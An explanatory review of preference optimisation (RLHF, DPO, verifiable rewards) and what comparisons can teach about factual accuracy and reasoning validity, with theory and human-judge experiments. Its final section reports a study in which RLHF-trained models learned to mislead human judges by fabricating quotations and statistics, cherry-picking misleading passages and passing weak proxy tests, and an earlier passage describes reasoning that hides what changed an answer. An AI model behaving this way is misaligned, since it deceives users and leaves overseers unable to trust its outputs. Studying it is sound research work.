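# Preference optimisation, factual accuracy and reasoning: what comparisons can teach and what must be checked separately

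## How models learn from comparisons, and what counts as a correct answer or a valid explanation

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A judge marks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then shifts the model towards responses like that one. Developers do this late in training, after the model has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. That earlier stage gives the model fluency and a store of information but no particular tendency to do as asked. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an early GPT model that received a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Comparisons are one of the main tools for teaching models to do what the prompt asks.

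Comparisons suit qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as clarity or tone. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer. But many prompts do have a right answer, and the arguments for it can be sound or unsound. Whether training on comparisons can make a model state facts correctly or reason in a required way depends on what information the comparisons add to the training.

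### Preference pairs and the scores behind them

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". In an example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the prompt asks whether garlic, as a natural antibiotic, helps with colds. The chosen response is that it can help but may make you stink. The rejected response is that garlic is possibly one of the best natural antibiotics out there. The chosen response is more measured, but it still includes the claim that garlic can help with a cold, and the label does not establish that this is true. More generally, Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative shown, and that both responses in a pair may be right or both may be wrong.

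Labels can come from paid annotators, votes on Reddit or Stack Exchange, or another language model. Annotators compare two responses, or rank a longer list that a program then breaks into pairs (four ranked responses yield six pairs). GPT-4 ranked the responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Judging a response is easier than writing one because, as Jurafsky and Martin note, an annotator needs an opinion about the end result but no knowledge of how to produce it. Training usually discards the strength of that opinion. Annotators for Anthropic's early models marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, and the developers then kept only which response was preferred.

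To learn from such data a developer needs some account of how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance that A beats B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

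Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points wins about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each prediction the same. No point on the scale therefore corresponds to "true" or "good enough". Comparing two false responses, one slightly less false than the other, produces the same sort of data as comparing two true ones.

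### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these scores into training in three steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of many further prompts, and the team trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score, to predict those rankings under the Bradley-Terry formula. In the last step the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. In its basic form the objective is

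$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the end of the first step. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Without the penalty, training would push the model towards text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

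The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but their instructions matter more here. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The formulas would have been the same under either instruction. The team also measured truthfulness separately, using a set of questions called TruthfulQA and counting how often models invented information in tasks such as summarising.

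Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by a shorter road. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can write down the best solution to the RLHF objective exactly:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words: take the probability that the reference model gives a response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. What remains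 is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).
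- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen reference model gives to the same response.
- $h_\theta(y)$ compares those two probabilities: it is positive if the model in training gives $y$ a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if it gives a lower one.
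- $\beta$ is the price of drifting, as before, and $\sigma$ the logistic function.

At the start of training the two models are the same, so $h_\theta$ is zero for every response and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose that after some updates the chosen response has become twice as likely as it was and the rejected one half as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get larger updates. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so, as Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* of the same course, it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, provided that the rejected one's likelihood falls faster.

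This loss uses four probabilities and a single bit that records which of two responses was preferred. It has no term for truth or for the steps of an argument. A physicist who checked every line and a coin toss lead to the same update if they pick the same response. Because the probabilities are for whole responses, the pair doesn't record which sentence decided the comparison, or whether a spurious feature such as length did. RLHF trains a reward model first, but that model learns from the same bit.

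### Rewards that contain a check

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the response. On a school mathematics problem, the function extracts the final number, compares it with the known answer, and gives a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. If an instruction constrains the form of a response, a program tests whether the response complies. This method rewards correctness directly, but only where somebody has an answer key or can write the test. It does not check the working that leads to the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the published recipes for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Kimi K1.5, reward the written reasoning largely for arriving at the right answer.

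Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They collected 800,000 such labels across 75,000 solutions and trained a process reward model to predict them. They did this partly because checking only the final answer was known to give full marks to solutions that reach the right number by wrong reasoning.

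The people in that experiment checked steps, but the model trained on their labels only estimates how they would have labelled a step. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased, miscalibrated and open to exploitation. When a program tests a step against a stated rule, the result is "checked rather than predicted", as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) puts it.

### Accuracy, validity and faithfulness

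Suppose a model is asked for the average speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2 h 15 min. The time is 2.25 hours, so the correct answer is 80 km/h. Response A gives 80 km/h "because 180 / 2.15 = 80". Response B converts the time to 2.25 hours and sets up the right division, but makes an arithmetic error and gives 85 km/h.

Final-answer accuracy concerns the conclusion alone. A is right and B is wrong.

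An explanation is valid if its steps are true and support the conclusion. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) requires each step to be correct under the rules of the domain, and the steps to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A's explanation is invalid because it treats fifteen minutes as 0.15 of an hour instead of 0.25. Its working also doesn't lead to 80, since 180 / 2.15 is about 83.7. B's method is sound, but its last line contains an arithmetic error. Strictly, that makes B's explanation invalid too, though redoing the division would give the right speed.

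Explanation faithfulness is harder to judge, because it depends on whether the stated steps describe what actually led the model to its answer. The text alone can't show this for either A or B. The model that wrote A may have recalled the answer from a similar problem in its training data and added the working afterwards, and the model that wrote B may have accurately reported a division it got wrong. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the model's answer, while the written reasoning hardly changes and never mentions the hint.

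An explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached its answer and still be wrong, or convince people without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" to mean how convincing people find an explanation, and describes confusing it with faithfulness as dangerous. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

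In real outputs, as in the contrived train example, one of these properties can be present without another. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems whose every step a program can check. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid derivation, even though the models had trained only on valid ones. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues also found reasoning errors in 24 of 154 correct answers that three frontier models gave to hard physics questions. Neither result is about faithfulness, as Puduppully and colleagues point out for their own. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which did examine faithfulness, found no consistently clear association between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across datasets and models.

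Suppose a judge compares the two train responses and writes "A is better". The judge may have used an answer key, preferred the shorter response, or made the same mistake as A and read 15 minutes as 0.15 hours. The label is the same in every case, and DPO trains the model to favour the whole of A over B, including the mistaken "2.15" as well as the correct "80". If the judge had preferred B for its method, DPO would likewise have favoured B's wrong answer, 85. An answer check would give A full marks and B none. A careful step-by-step marker would fault A at the conversion and B at the division. This is the most informative of these judgements, but it still doesn't show whether either explanation is faithful.

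### What it would mean to enforce a way of reasoning

Training makes a way of reasoning more likely but does not guarantee it on every prompt. In the formula for the best solution to the RLHF objective, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is positive for any finite reward, so a response that the reference model could produce never drops to probability zero. The effect can still be very strong. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 22,000. However, that figure describes an ideal solution for a reward that already scores valid reasoning higher, and real training only approximates that solution from a limited set of prompts. Verifiable rewards in the *Tulu 3* form carry the same penalty term and give no guarantee either. To guarantee valid reasoning, a developer would need a check at the time of use, such as a program that tests every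 step and withholds any response that fails. That is feasible for arithmetic and formal proofs, but much less so for an explanation in ordinary prose.

Preference labels can still carry good information. Lambert describes mathematics datasets in which the chosen response has the correct answer and the rejected response an incorrect one, and datasets in which code checks whether a response followed an instruction. A developer could also pair valid derivations with invalid ones. Training with DPO on such pairs may well make a model more accurate, but the responses were checked before training began, and the same loss would also run on pairs that nobody had checked. So when a model becomes more accurate or reasons better after preference optimisation, we need evidence of whether the method itself provided the check or only passed on the results of one made elsewhere.

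## Theory: what pairwise comparisons can and cannot teach

Even if the chosen response in every training pair is more accurate than the rejected one, a model trained on those pairs could still learn to favour something other than accuracy, because accurate responses may also tend to be longer or more confident. For models much simpler than a real language model, one can calculate how much weight training gives each property.

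### How style gains weight alongside quality

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, do the calculation for log-linear policies. Such a policy describes each response by a fixed list of numbers, its features $\phi$, and gives the response a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi)$. Training can change only the weights $\theta$. Some features are causal, meaning they determine how good the response really is, and the rest are spurious. The team assumes that changing only the spurious features would not change people's preferences.

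Write $\Delta\phi$ for the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. Let $\mu$ be the average of $\Delta\phi$ over the data, and $\Sigma$ the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$, which records how large the differences are and how they go together. As long as score differences stay small, a straight line is a good stand-in for the logistic function, and the weights that minimise the DPO loss satisfy

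$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights from the reference model.

Take two features, quality (for a factual question, accuracy) and style. Set $\beta$ to 1, the mean square of each difference to 1, and the average product of the two differences to 0.4, so that the response with more style also tends to be the better one. On average the chosen response leads by 0.05 on quality and 0.03 on style. The condition becomes

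$$\begin{aligned}\theta_q + 0.4\,\theta_s &= 0.10\\ 0.4\,\theta_q + \theta_s &= 0.06\end{aligned}$$

The solution gives quality a weight of about 0.090 and style about 0.024, so style gets about a fifth of the total weight. With these weights, a response that is one unit worse in quality still scores higher if its style is more than 3.8 units higher.

Moya and colleagues trace spurious weight to two properties of the data: a mean difference in style between chosen and rejected responses, and a correlation between style and quality. They call the effect of the correlation "leakage", but it doesn't always add to the style weight. Their formula subtracts it, and in this example it reduces the weight. With no correlation, the style weight would have been 0.06. With the correlation but no mean difference in style, it would have been about −0.048, and the model would have penalised style. They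 prove that if either property is present, the spurious weight is "generically" different from zero, meaning that it is zero only when the two effects cancel exactly.

Exact cancellation has a natural cause. In the example, it happens when the mean style difference is 0.02, which is also the difference we would see if judges followed the Bradley-Terry formula and scored quality alone. The style difference would then come only from style's correlation with quality (0.4 × 0.05). Quality can't explain the remaining 0.01, which accounts for all of the positive style weight.

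A more general result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) limits the claim in the same way. Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the share of comparisons in which one response beats another if each response can be assigned a positive number such that the odds of A beating B equal A's number divided by B's. In that case, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the scores, training recovers the shares exactly for every pair of responses that the data compares. If only quality influenced the judges, a model that could represent quality would learn to put no weight on style.

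The theorem by Moya and colleagues therefore matters where one of these conditions fails. Judges may respond a little to style, their choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, or training may stop early. The first update moves the weights in proportion to $\mu$. In the example, style gets three eighths of that initial movement, and it would get two sevenths even in the case where its final weight is zero. In one of the team's simulations, where the labels depended only on the causal features, the weight on spurious features overshot its predicted value and then drifted down, but it was still too high after 15,000 steps.

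If no set of scores fits the data exactly, training finds the scores that fit best on average over the pairs compared. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and the three pairs are equally common. The best fit is three equal scores, which predict 50% for every pair and so capture none of the three preferences. Even a perfect fit captures only what judges prefer. If 70% of them choose a fluent false answer over a clumsy true one, the fitted model gives the false answer a 70% chance of winning.

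More data of the same kind doesn't remove the style weight. Moya and colleagues split a model's shortfall in deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks as pairs accumulate, and an error caused by differences between training and deployment, which more pairs don't reduce. Their proof assumes bounded features and weights, small score differences, and deployment data not too different from the training data. The style weight is harmless while style still predicts quality as it did in training, but becomes harmful when that relation weakens or reverses, for instance if users start asking about a subject on which confident answers are usually wrong.

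The team simulated a reversal with a small neural network, which lies outside the theorem's assumptions. They passed causal and spurious features through a random mixing function, so that the network couldn't directly tell them apart, and trained it on pairs in which the two agreed. On pairs where the spurious features pointed to the worse item, the network chose the better item about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs didn't improve this result. However, the set-up favoured reliance on the spurious features. The genuine measurements of quality carried noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, against 0.15 for the main spurious feature, so the spurious feature predicted the training labels well. Obscure facts may present a similar problem, since a model may have little information about which claim is true but can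 easily detect which response sounds more confident.

Moya and colleagues ran a test closer to practice, using DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to choose between two described hotels. They computed the labels from price, distance, star rating and amenities, so every label was correct. But in the 5,000 training pairs, the better hotel almost always also had a newer building, a larger lobby and more employees, none of which affected the labels. The model still learned to rely partly on these details. It chose correctly on 92% of new pairs of the same kind, 74% when the details were unrelated to quality, and 64% when they favoured the worse hotel.

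### Training on ties

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is to add ties to the training data and label them at random. Suppose the model gives one response in a tie a score $m$ higher than the other. Averaged over the two possible labels, the DPO loss on the pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest when $m$ is zero. The two responses have the same quality, so only the spurious features can produce a gap, and training closes it by shrinking the weights on those features.

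If 30% of the training pairs in the two-feature example are ties, and the mean square of their style differences is five times that of the ordinary pairs, the style weight falls from 0.024 to about 0.007 and the quality weight rises from 0.090 to 0.097. The general guarantee uses the same small-score assumption as before. It also assumes that tied pairs really are equal in quality and that the ties do not strengthen the net signal in favour of the spurious features.

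Ties also helped in experiments. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the neural network's accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70%. With 30% ties, the hotel model kept its 92% accuracy on familiar pairs and reached 83% and 87% on the two altered tests. Extra data alone doesn't explain the gain, because the same number of ties with a less useful contrast (the slightly better hotel still had the better irrelevant details) raised accuracy on the reversed test only to 77%. Even a 10% share of ties added about 11 points on that test. However, all the data was synthetic, and the team had no general method for constructing ties.

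For factual questions, a developer can create some ties without checking any facts. If a response is rewritten at twice the length with every claim unchanged, the two versions are equally accurate, whether the claims are true or false. Training on such pairs weakens the influence of length, which style-debiased versions of DPO try to do by other means. The model still has to learn which claims are true from the ordinary pairs.

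Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work out which ties are worth the training time. A tie whose two responses already get equal scores has no effect. One with a large gap has a strong effect, though not always a useful one, because DPO readjusts the other weights in response. To compute a tie's full effect, a developer needs the curvature of the loss and some measure of the model's reliance on spurious features. In a log-linear policy, picking the ties with the largest computed effects is, to a first approximation, the best choice as long as ties carry little weight in training.

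A rule that needs less computation ranks ties only by the size of the score gap $m$, which a developer gets by running the trained and reference models. If the style differences among the candidate ties follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape as in the training data, the expected benefit is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. A tie with a gap of 2 therefore has about twelve times the expected benefit of a tie with a gap of 0.5. In experiments on log-linear policies, neural networks and language models, selected ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of ties chosen at random.

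### Why a good strategy can lose most of its comparisons

A reasoning strategy applies to many problems, but each comparison judges its result on only one. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that the best strategy overall can lose most of its comparisons, even if every judgement is correct and comparisons are unlimited.

One paper models training after the next-word prediction stage as routing. The language model already contains a set $S$ of strategies, called circuits, and further training changes only which strategy it applies to which query. The paper cites evidence that this is roughly what happens: training on worked solutions helps even when the solutions are wrong, reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, and reasoning behaviours already appear in models before such training. There are far more possible queries than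 internal states to represent them, so the language model has to treat many different queries alike.

This example has three queries that a model can't tell apart and three strategies for answering them. The direct strategy simply answers. The backtracking strategy rechecks its steps and starts again when something looks wrong, which makes easy answers slightly worse to read but corrects some hard ones. The specialist strategy works only on the third query. The numbers are utilities, meaning how good each result really is.

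| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Backtracking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |

The last column comes from a voting rule called the Borda count, in which a candidate earns one point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. Here the queries are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. Zhao and colleagues build on an earlier proof that standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule. Backtracking is never bad on any query, though it is never the best, and it has the higher total utility. The direct strategy would still win under the Borda count, by 4 points to 3.

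A better algorithm couldn't fix this using the same rankings. If backtracking's utility on the third query were 0.1 instead of 0.6, every ranking would stay the same, but the direct strategy would become better, by 2.0 to 1.9. An algorithm that receives only rankings can't distinguish the two cases. The problem also depends on the model being unable to tell the queries apart. If it could, the rankings would be enough to teach it to answer the first two directly and use the specialist on the third, for a total of 3.0.

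Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. For any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns from comparisons alone, there is some objective on which the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor of at least the order of $\sqrt{|S|}$. With a hundred times as many strategies, this lower bound is ten times as large. The proof groups queries that the model will route in nearly the same way however it is trained, then constructs an objective that requires a different strategy for each group. Besides the routing model, the theorem assumes that possible queries far outnumber both strategies and internal states. Because it is a worst-case result, it doesn't establish whether correctness in mathematics, for example, is one of the objectives with this gap.

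More comparisons would not expose the mistake in the three-query example, where the direct strategy beats backtracking on two of the three queries, a win rate of 67%. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that win rate is the only evaluation that rests on preference data alone, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities. They require such an evaluation to meet two conditions. For one query, one response and one rival, it must rise with the probability that judges prefer the response. Over many queries, responses and rivals, it must weight each by how often it occurs.

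Zhang and Ranganath take this as a reason to organise the field around win rate, and they point out that DPO doesn't strictly optimise it, since its loss can improve without the win rate improving. For anyone who cares about accuracy, the result is a reason to look beyond win rate, because measuring accuracy requires information from outside the preferences, such as an answer key.

### The backtracking experiment

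Zhao and colleagues think that backtracking in real reasoning models is a compromise candidate of this sort. When they examined how the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 solved mathematics and logic problems, they found that the vast majority of its reversals served no purpose. They attribute this to the model's inability to tell reliably when it has made a mistake, which means it has to recheck often to catch the mistakes that matter. In a related test, they tampered with models' written reasoning. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model became substantially less accurate, while a version trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning lost much less accuracy and was hardly affected when the word "not" was inserted at random.

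To see how judges treat backtracking, the team took 50 questions from the MATH and LiveBench benchmarks and selected two correct responses to each, one with backtracking and one without. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro served as the annotator. One version of the prompt used OpenAI's labelling instructions for InstructGPT, and another was just a short request to pick the better response. The model chose the response without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases with both prompts.

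This is modest evidence. A model stood in for human judges, there were only 50 questions, and nobody trained a model on the resulting labels to see whether it stopped backtracking. The choices were reasonable, since both answers were right and one took longer to read. But if judges mostly see backtracking on problems that don't require it, even reasonable labels will discourage it, and the model will backtrack less on problems that do.

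### Recovering what rankings leave out

One reply is that real judges are inconsistent, and their inconsistency can reveal how strong a preference is. Suppose the judges in the three-query example follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the utilities as scores. On each of the first two queries, the direct strategy leads backtracking by 0.1 and wins 52.5% of comparisons. On the third, backtracking leads by 0.6 and wins 64.6%. Over all three queries, backtracking, the better strategy, now wins 53% of comparisons.

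Zhao and colleagues accept the mathematics but doubt that developers can rely on it. Nobody can verify that judges' errors follow this pattern, and a developer would have to know the pattern in advance to infer strength from it. A judge with an answer key may be just as certain about a trivial mistake as about a disastrous one.

They also prove that a similar pattern of noise isn't enough. If judges prefer A to B with probability $u_A/(u_A+u_B)$, where $u$ is utility, the lower bound on the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $|S|$ itself. This probability depends only on the ratio of the two utilities. A query on which two strategies achieve utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 therefore produces the same data as one on which they achieve 0.09 and 0.03, though the choice matters ten times as much on the first. The proof relies on some queries having lower utilities overall than others, whereas the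 $\sqrt{|S|}$ bound holds even if the utilities on every query add up to one.

Numerical scores are a more dependable remedy, and relatively few are needed. Zhao and colleagues use a result from the theory of elections, which shows that a voting rule can keep the worst-case loss within a constant factor if it supplements the rankings with a number of scores proportional to $\log^2|S|$. Going from a thousand candidates to a million only quadruples the number of scores needed, whereas the $\sqrt{|S|}$ bound for rankings alone grows about 32-fold. In the three-query example, a single score for backtracking on the third query would show whether its utility was 0.6 or 0.1. However, the scores have to track true utility, and the paper leaves open how to collect them.

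Verifiable rewards are scores of this kind. Online preference training with verified labels adds a coarser version of the same information to the pairs.

Judges could also declare a tie unless one response is clearly better. Direct and backtracking would then tie on the first two queries, and backtracking would win on the third. Zhao and colleagues expect this to work only for a narrow set of problems, where success is close to all or nothing. Questions with a definite right answer are often of this kind. If correctness is all that matters, the 50 pairs in the backtracking experiment were ties, and a developer could label them at random, as in tie training, instead of by the annotator's preference for brevity.

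A developer who knows that backtracking helps can tell annotators to reward it, or at least not to mark it down. This only works for strategies the developer already knows, so it can't be used to discover new ones. It also rewards responses that appear to backtrack, whether or not the backtracking was useful.

### When judging is easier than answering

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, in an idealised setting, RLHF gives the same result as DPO even though it trains a separate reward model first. The proof assumes exact optimisation, a reward model and a language model that can represent the same set of scoring functions, and an optimal policy that the language model can express. Neither the reward model nor the new responses it scores can add information to the comparisons it learned from.

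In practice, fitting a reward model first helps. Swamy and colleagues trained models to write summaries, using DPO throughout so that the algorithm couldn't explain any difference. Some models trained only on the original human comparisons. For others, a reward model fitted to the same comparisons ranked 25 new summaries per prompt, and the language model then trained on the best and worst of each batch. The second procedure's win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

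Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple standard from relatively few comparisons, and the language model then has to search only among policies that do well by that standard. If this is right, the advantage should vanish with unlimited comparisons. The explanation also fits some of their other results. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one of equal size, and nearly tripling the number of training prompts for the new summaries hardly helped.

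The team also tested cases in which judging should be no easier than writing. When summaries were only two words long, the advantage shrank to about one point. It disappeared when the team replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how much of a human-written reference summary reappears, in order, in the model's summary. To predict that score, a reward model would in effect need to store the reference summary for every prompt, and a model that had stored those summaries could simply write them out. The team acknowledges that these results support the explanation but do not prove it.

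By the same logic, isolated facts look more like the ROUGE-L case. A reward model with no source to consult can judge whether a response gives the right year for a treaty only if it has learned the year, and a language model that has learned the year can state it. A long derivation is more like an ordinary summary, because checking each step can be much easier than finding the steps. Swamy and colleagues tested neither, and their main measure of success was win rate, so they found a more efficient way to learn what judges prefer, including any preference for fluent errors.

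## Experiments with human judges: what wins a comparison

A response with a factual error can win a comparison because the judge may not notice the error, or may notice it and still like the rest of the response better. Either way, the response gets the "chosen" label, so what a model learns about facts from unchecked comparisons depends heavily on how well people spot errors and how much they mind them.

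### What overall ratings leave out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, took 900 texts, mostly news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides by four language models, and asked crowdworkers to mark each one for ten kinds of error. Other crowdworkers rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the prompt lowered it much less.

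Measurement error may explain part of this gap. Crowdworkers agreed closely about refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely about factual errors (0.64), and a regression tends to underestimate how much a flaw lowers ratings when people mark that flaw unreliably. Developers still have a problem, though, because errors that judges often miss can't lower their overall ratings much.

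People also found it hard to judge facts separately from a response's other qualities. Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different prompt, and crowdworkers correctly rated these lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as containing more factual errors, even though an off-topic response can still be accurate. The team suspects that people form an overall impression first, which then affects how they judge the details.

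Tone can create such an impression. The researchers instructed models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' marks with their own careful annotation of 300 examples for each kind of error. Crowdworkers underestimated the rate of factual errors, especially in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers concede that their own annotations aren't strictly unbiased.

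More assertive responses also tended to get higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the ratings, since better responses may also sound more confident. Llama 2 13B, one of the models tested, was trained with RLHF on a large amount of preference data, and it sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of rated quality. But the models differ in many ways besides their training, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A better test would compare one model before and after RLHF.

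### Training a model on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran that test. They distinguish three rewards:

- True correctness is what the developer wants. Establishing it usually takes experts with unlimited time, which costs too much for large-scale training.
- The human rating is the verdict of an individual person with limited time.
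- The trained proxy is an automatic stand-in for the human rating, usually a reward model, and training uses only this.

If judges have a weakness, the proxy may share it. A model that learns to exploit the proxy may also mislead the judges, and its ratings will rise even if its answers are no more correct.

To measure all three, the team chose two tasks with known answers. QuALITY asks questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had established which answer was correct. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

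The team trained models in three set-ups. For the "general" reward on QuALITY, they fitted a reward model to 38,716 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two responses. For the "task-specific" reward, they used people's ratings of single answers with arguments instead. They had too little human data to fit a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot had typically written two or three simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This proxy had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63) and higher than that between true correctness and human verdicts (0.49).

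Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then judged the question-answering models. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Each group assessed the models' responses to 250 questions, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written each response. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program. Readers could consult the passage, and programmers could run the code on their own tests.

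Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely moved.

| Set-up | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so easier or harder questions can't explain the increase. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, judges made the wrong call 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

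Carelessness does not seem to explain the higher error rates either. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people do not account for the higher averages. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten judges (p = 0.049).

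Judges' written comments help explain why the trained models were more convincing. Both versions fabricated evidence, but the initial model's fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In a question about open-access publishing, the trained model invented quotations full of economic figures, and a judge agreed because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also picked real but misleading fragments from the passage. The initial model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, wrong arguments defended one answer throughout, and their flaws in causal reasoning were subtler.

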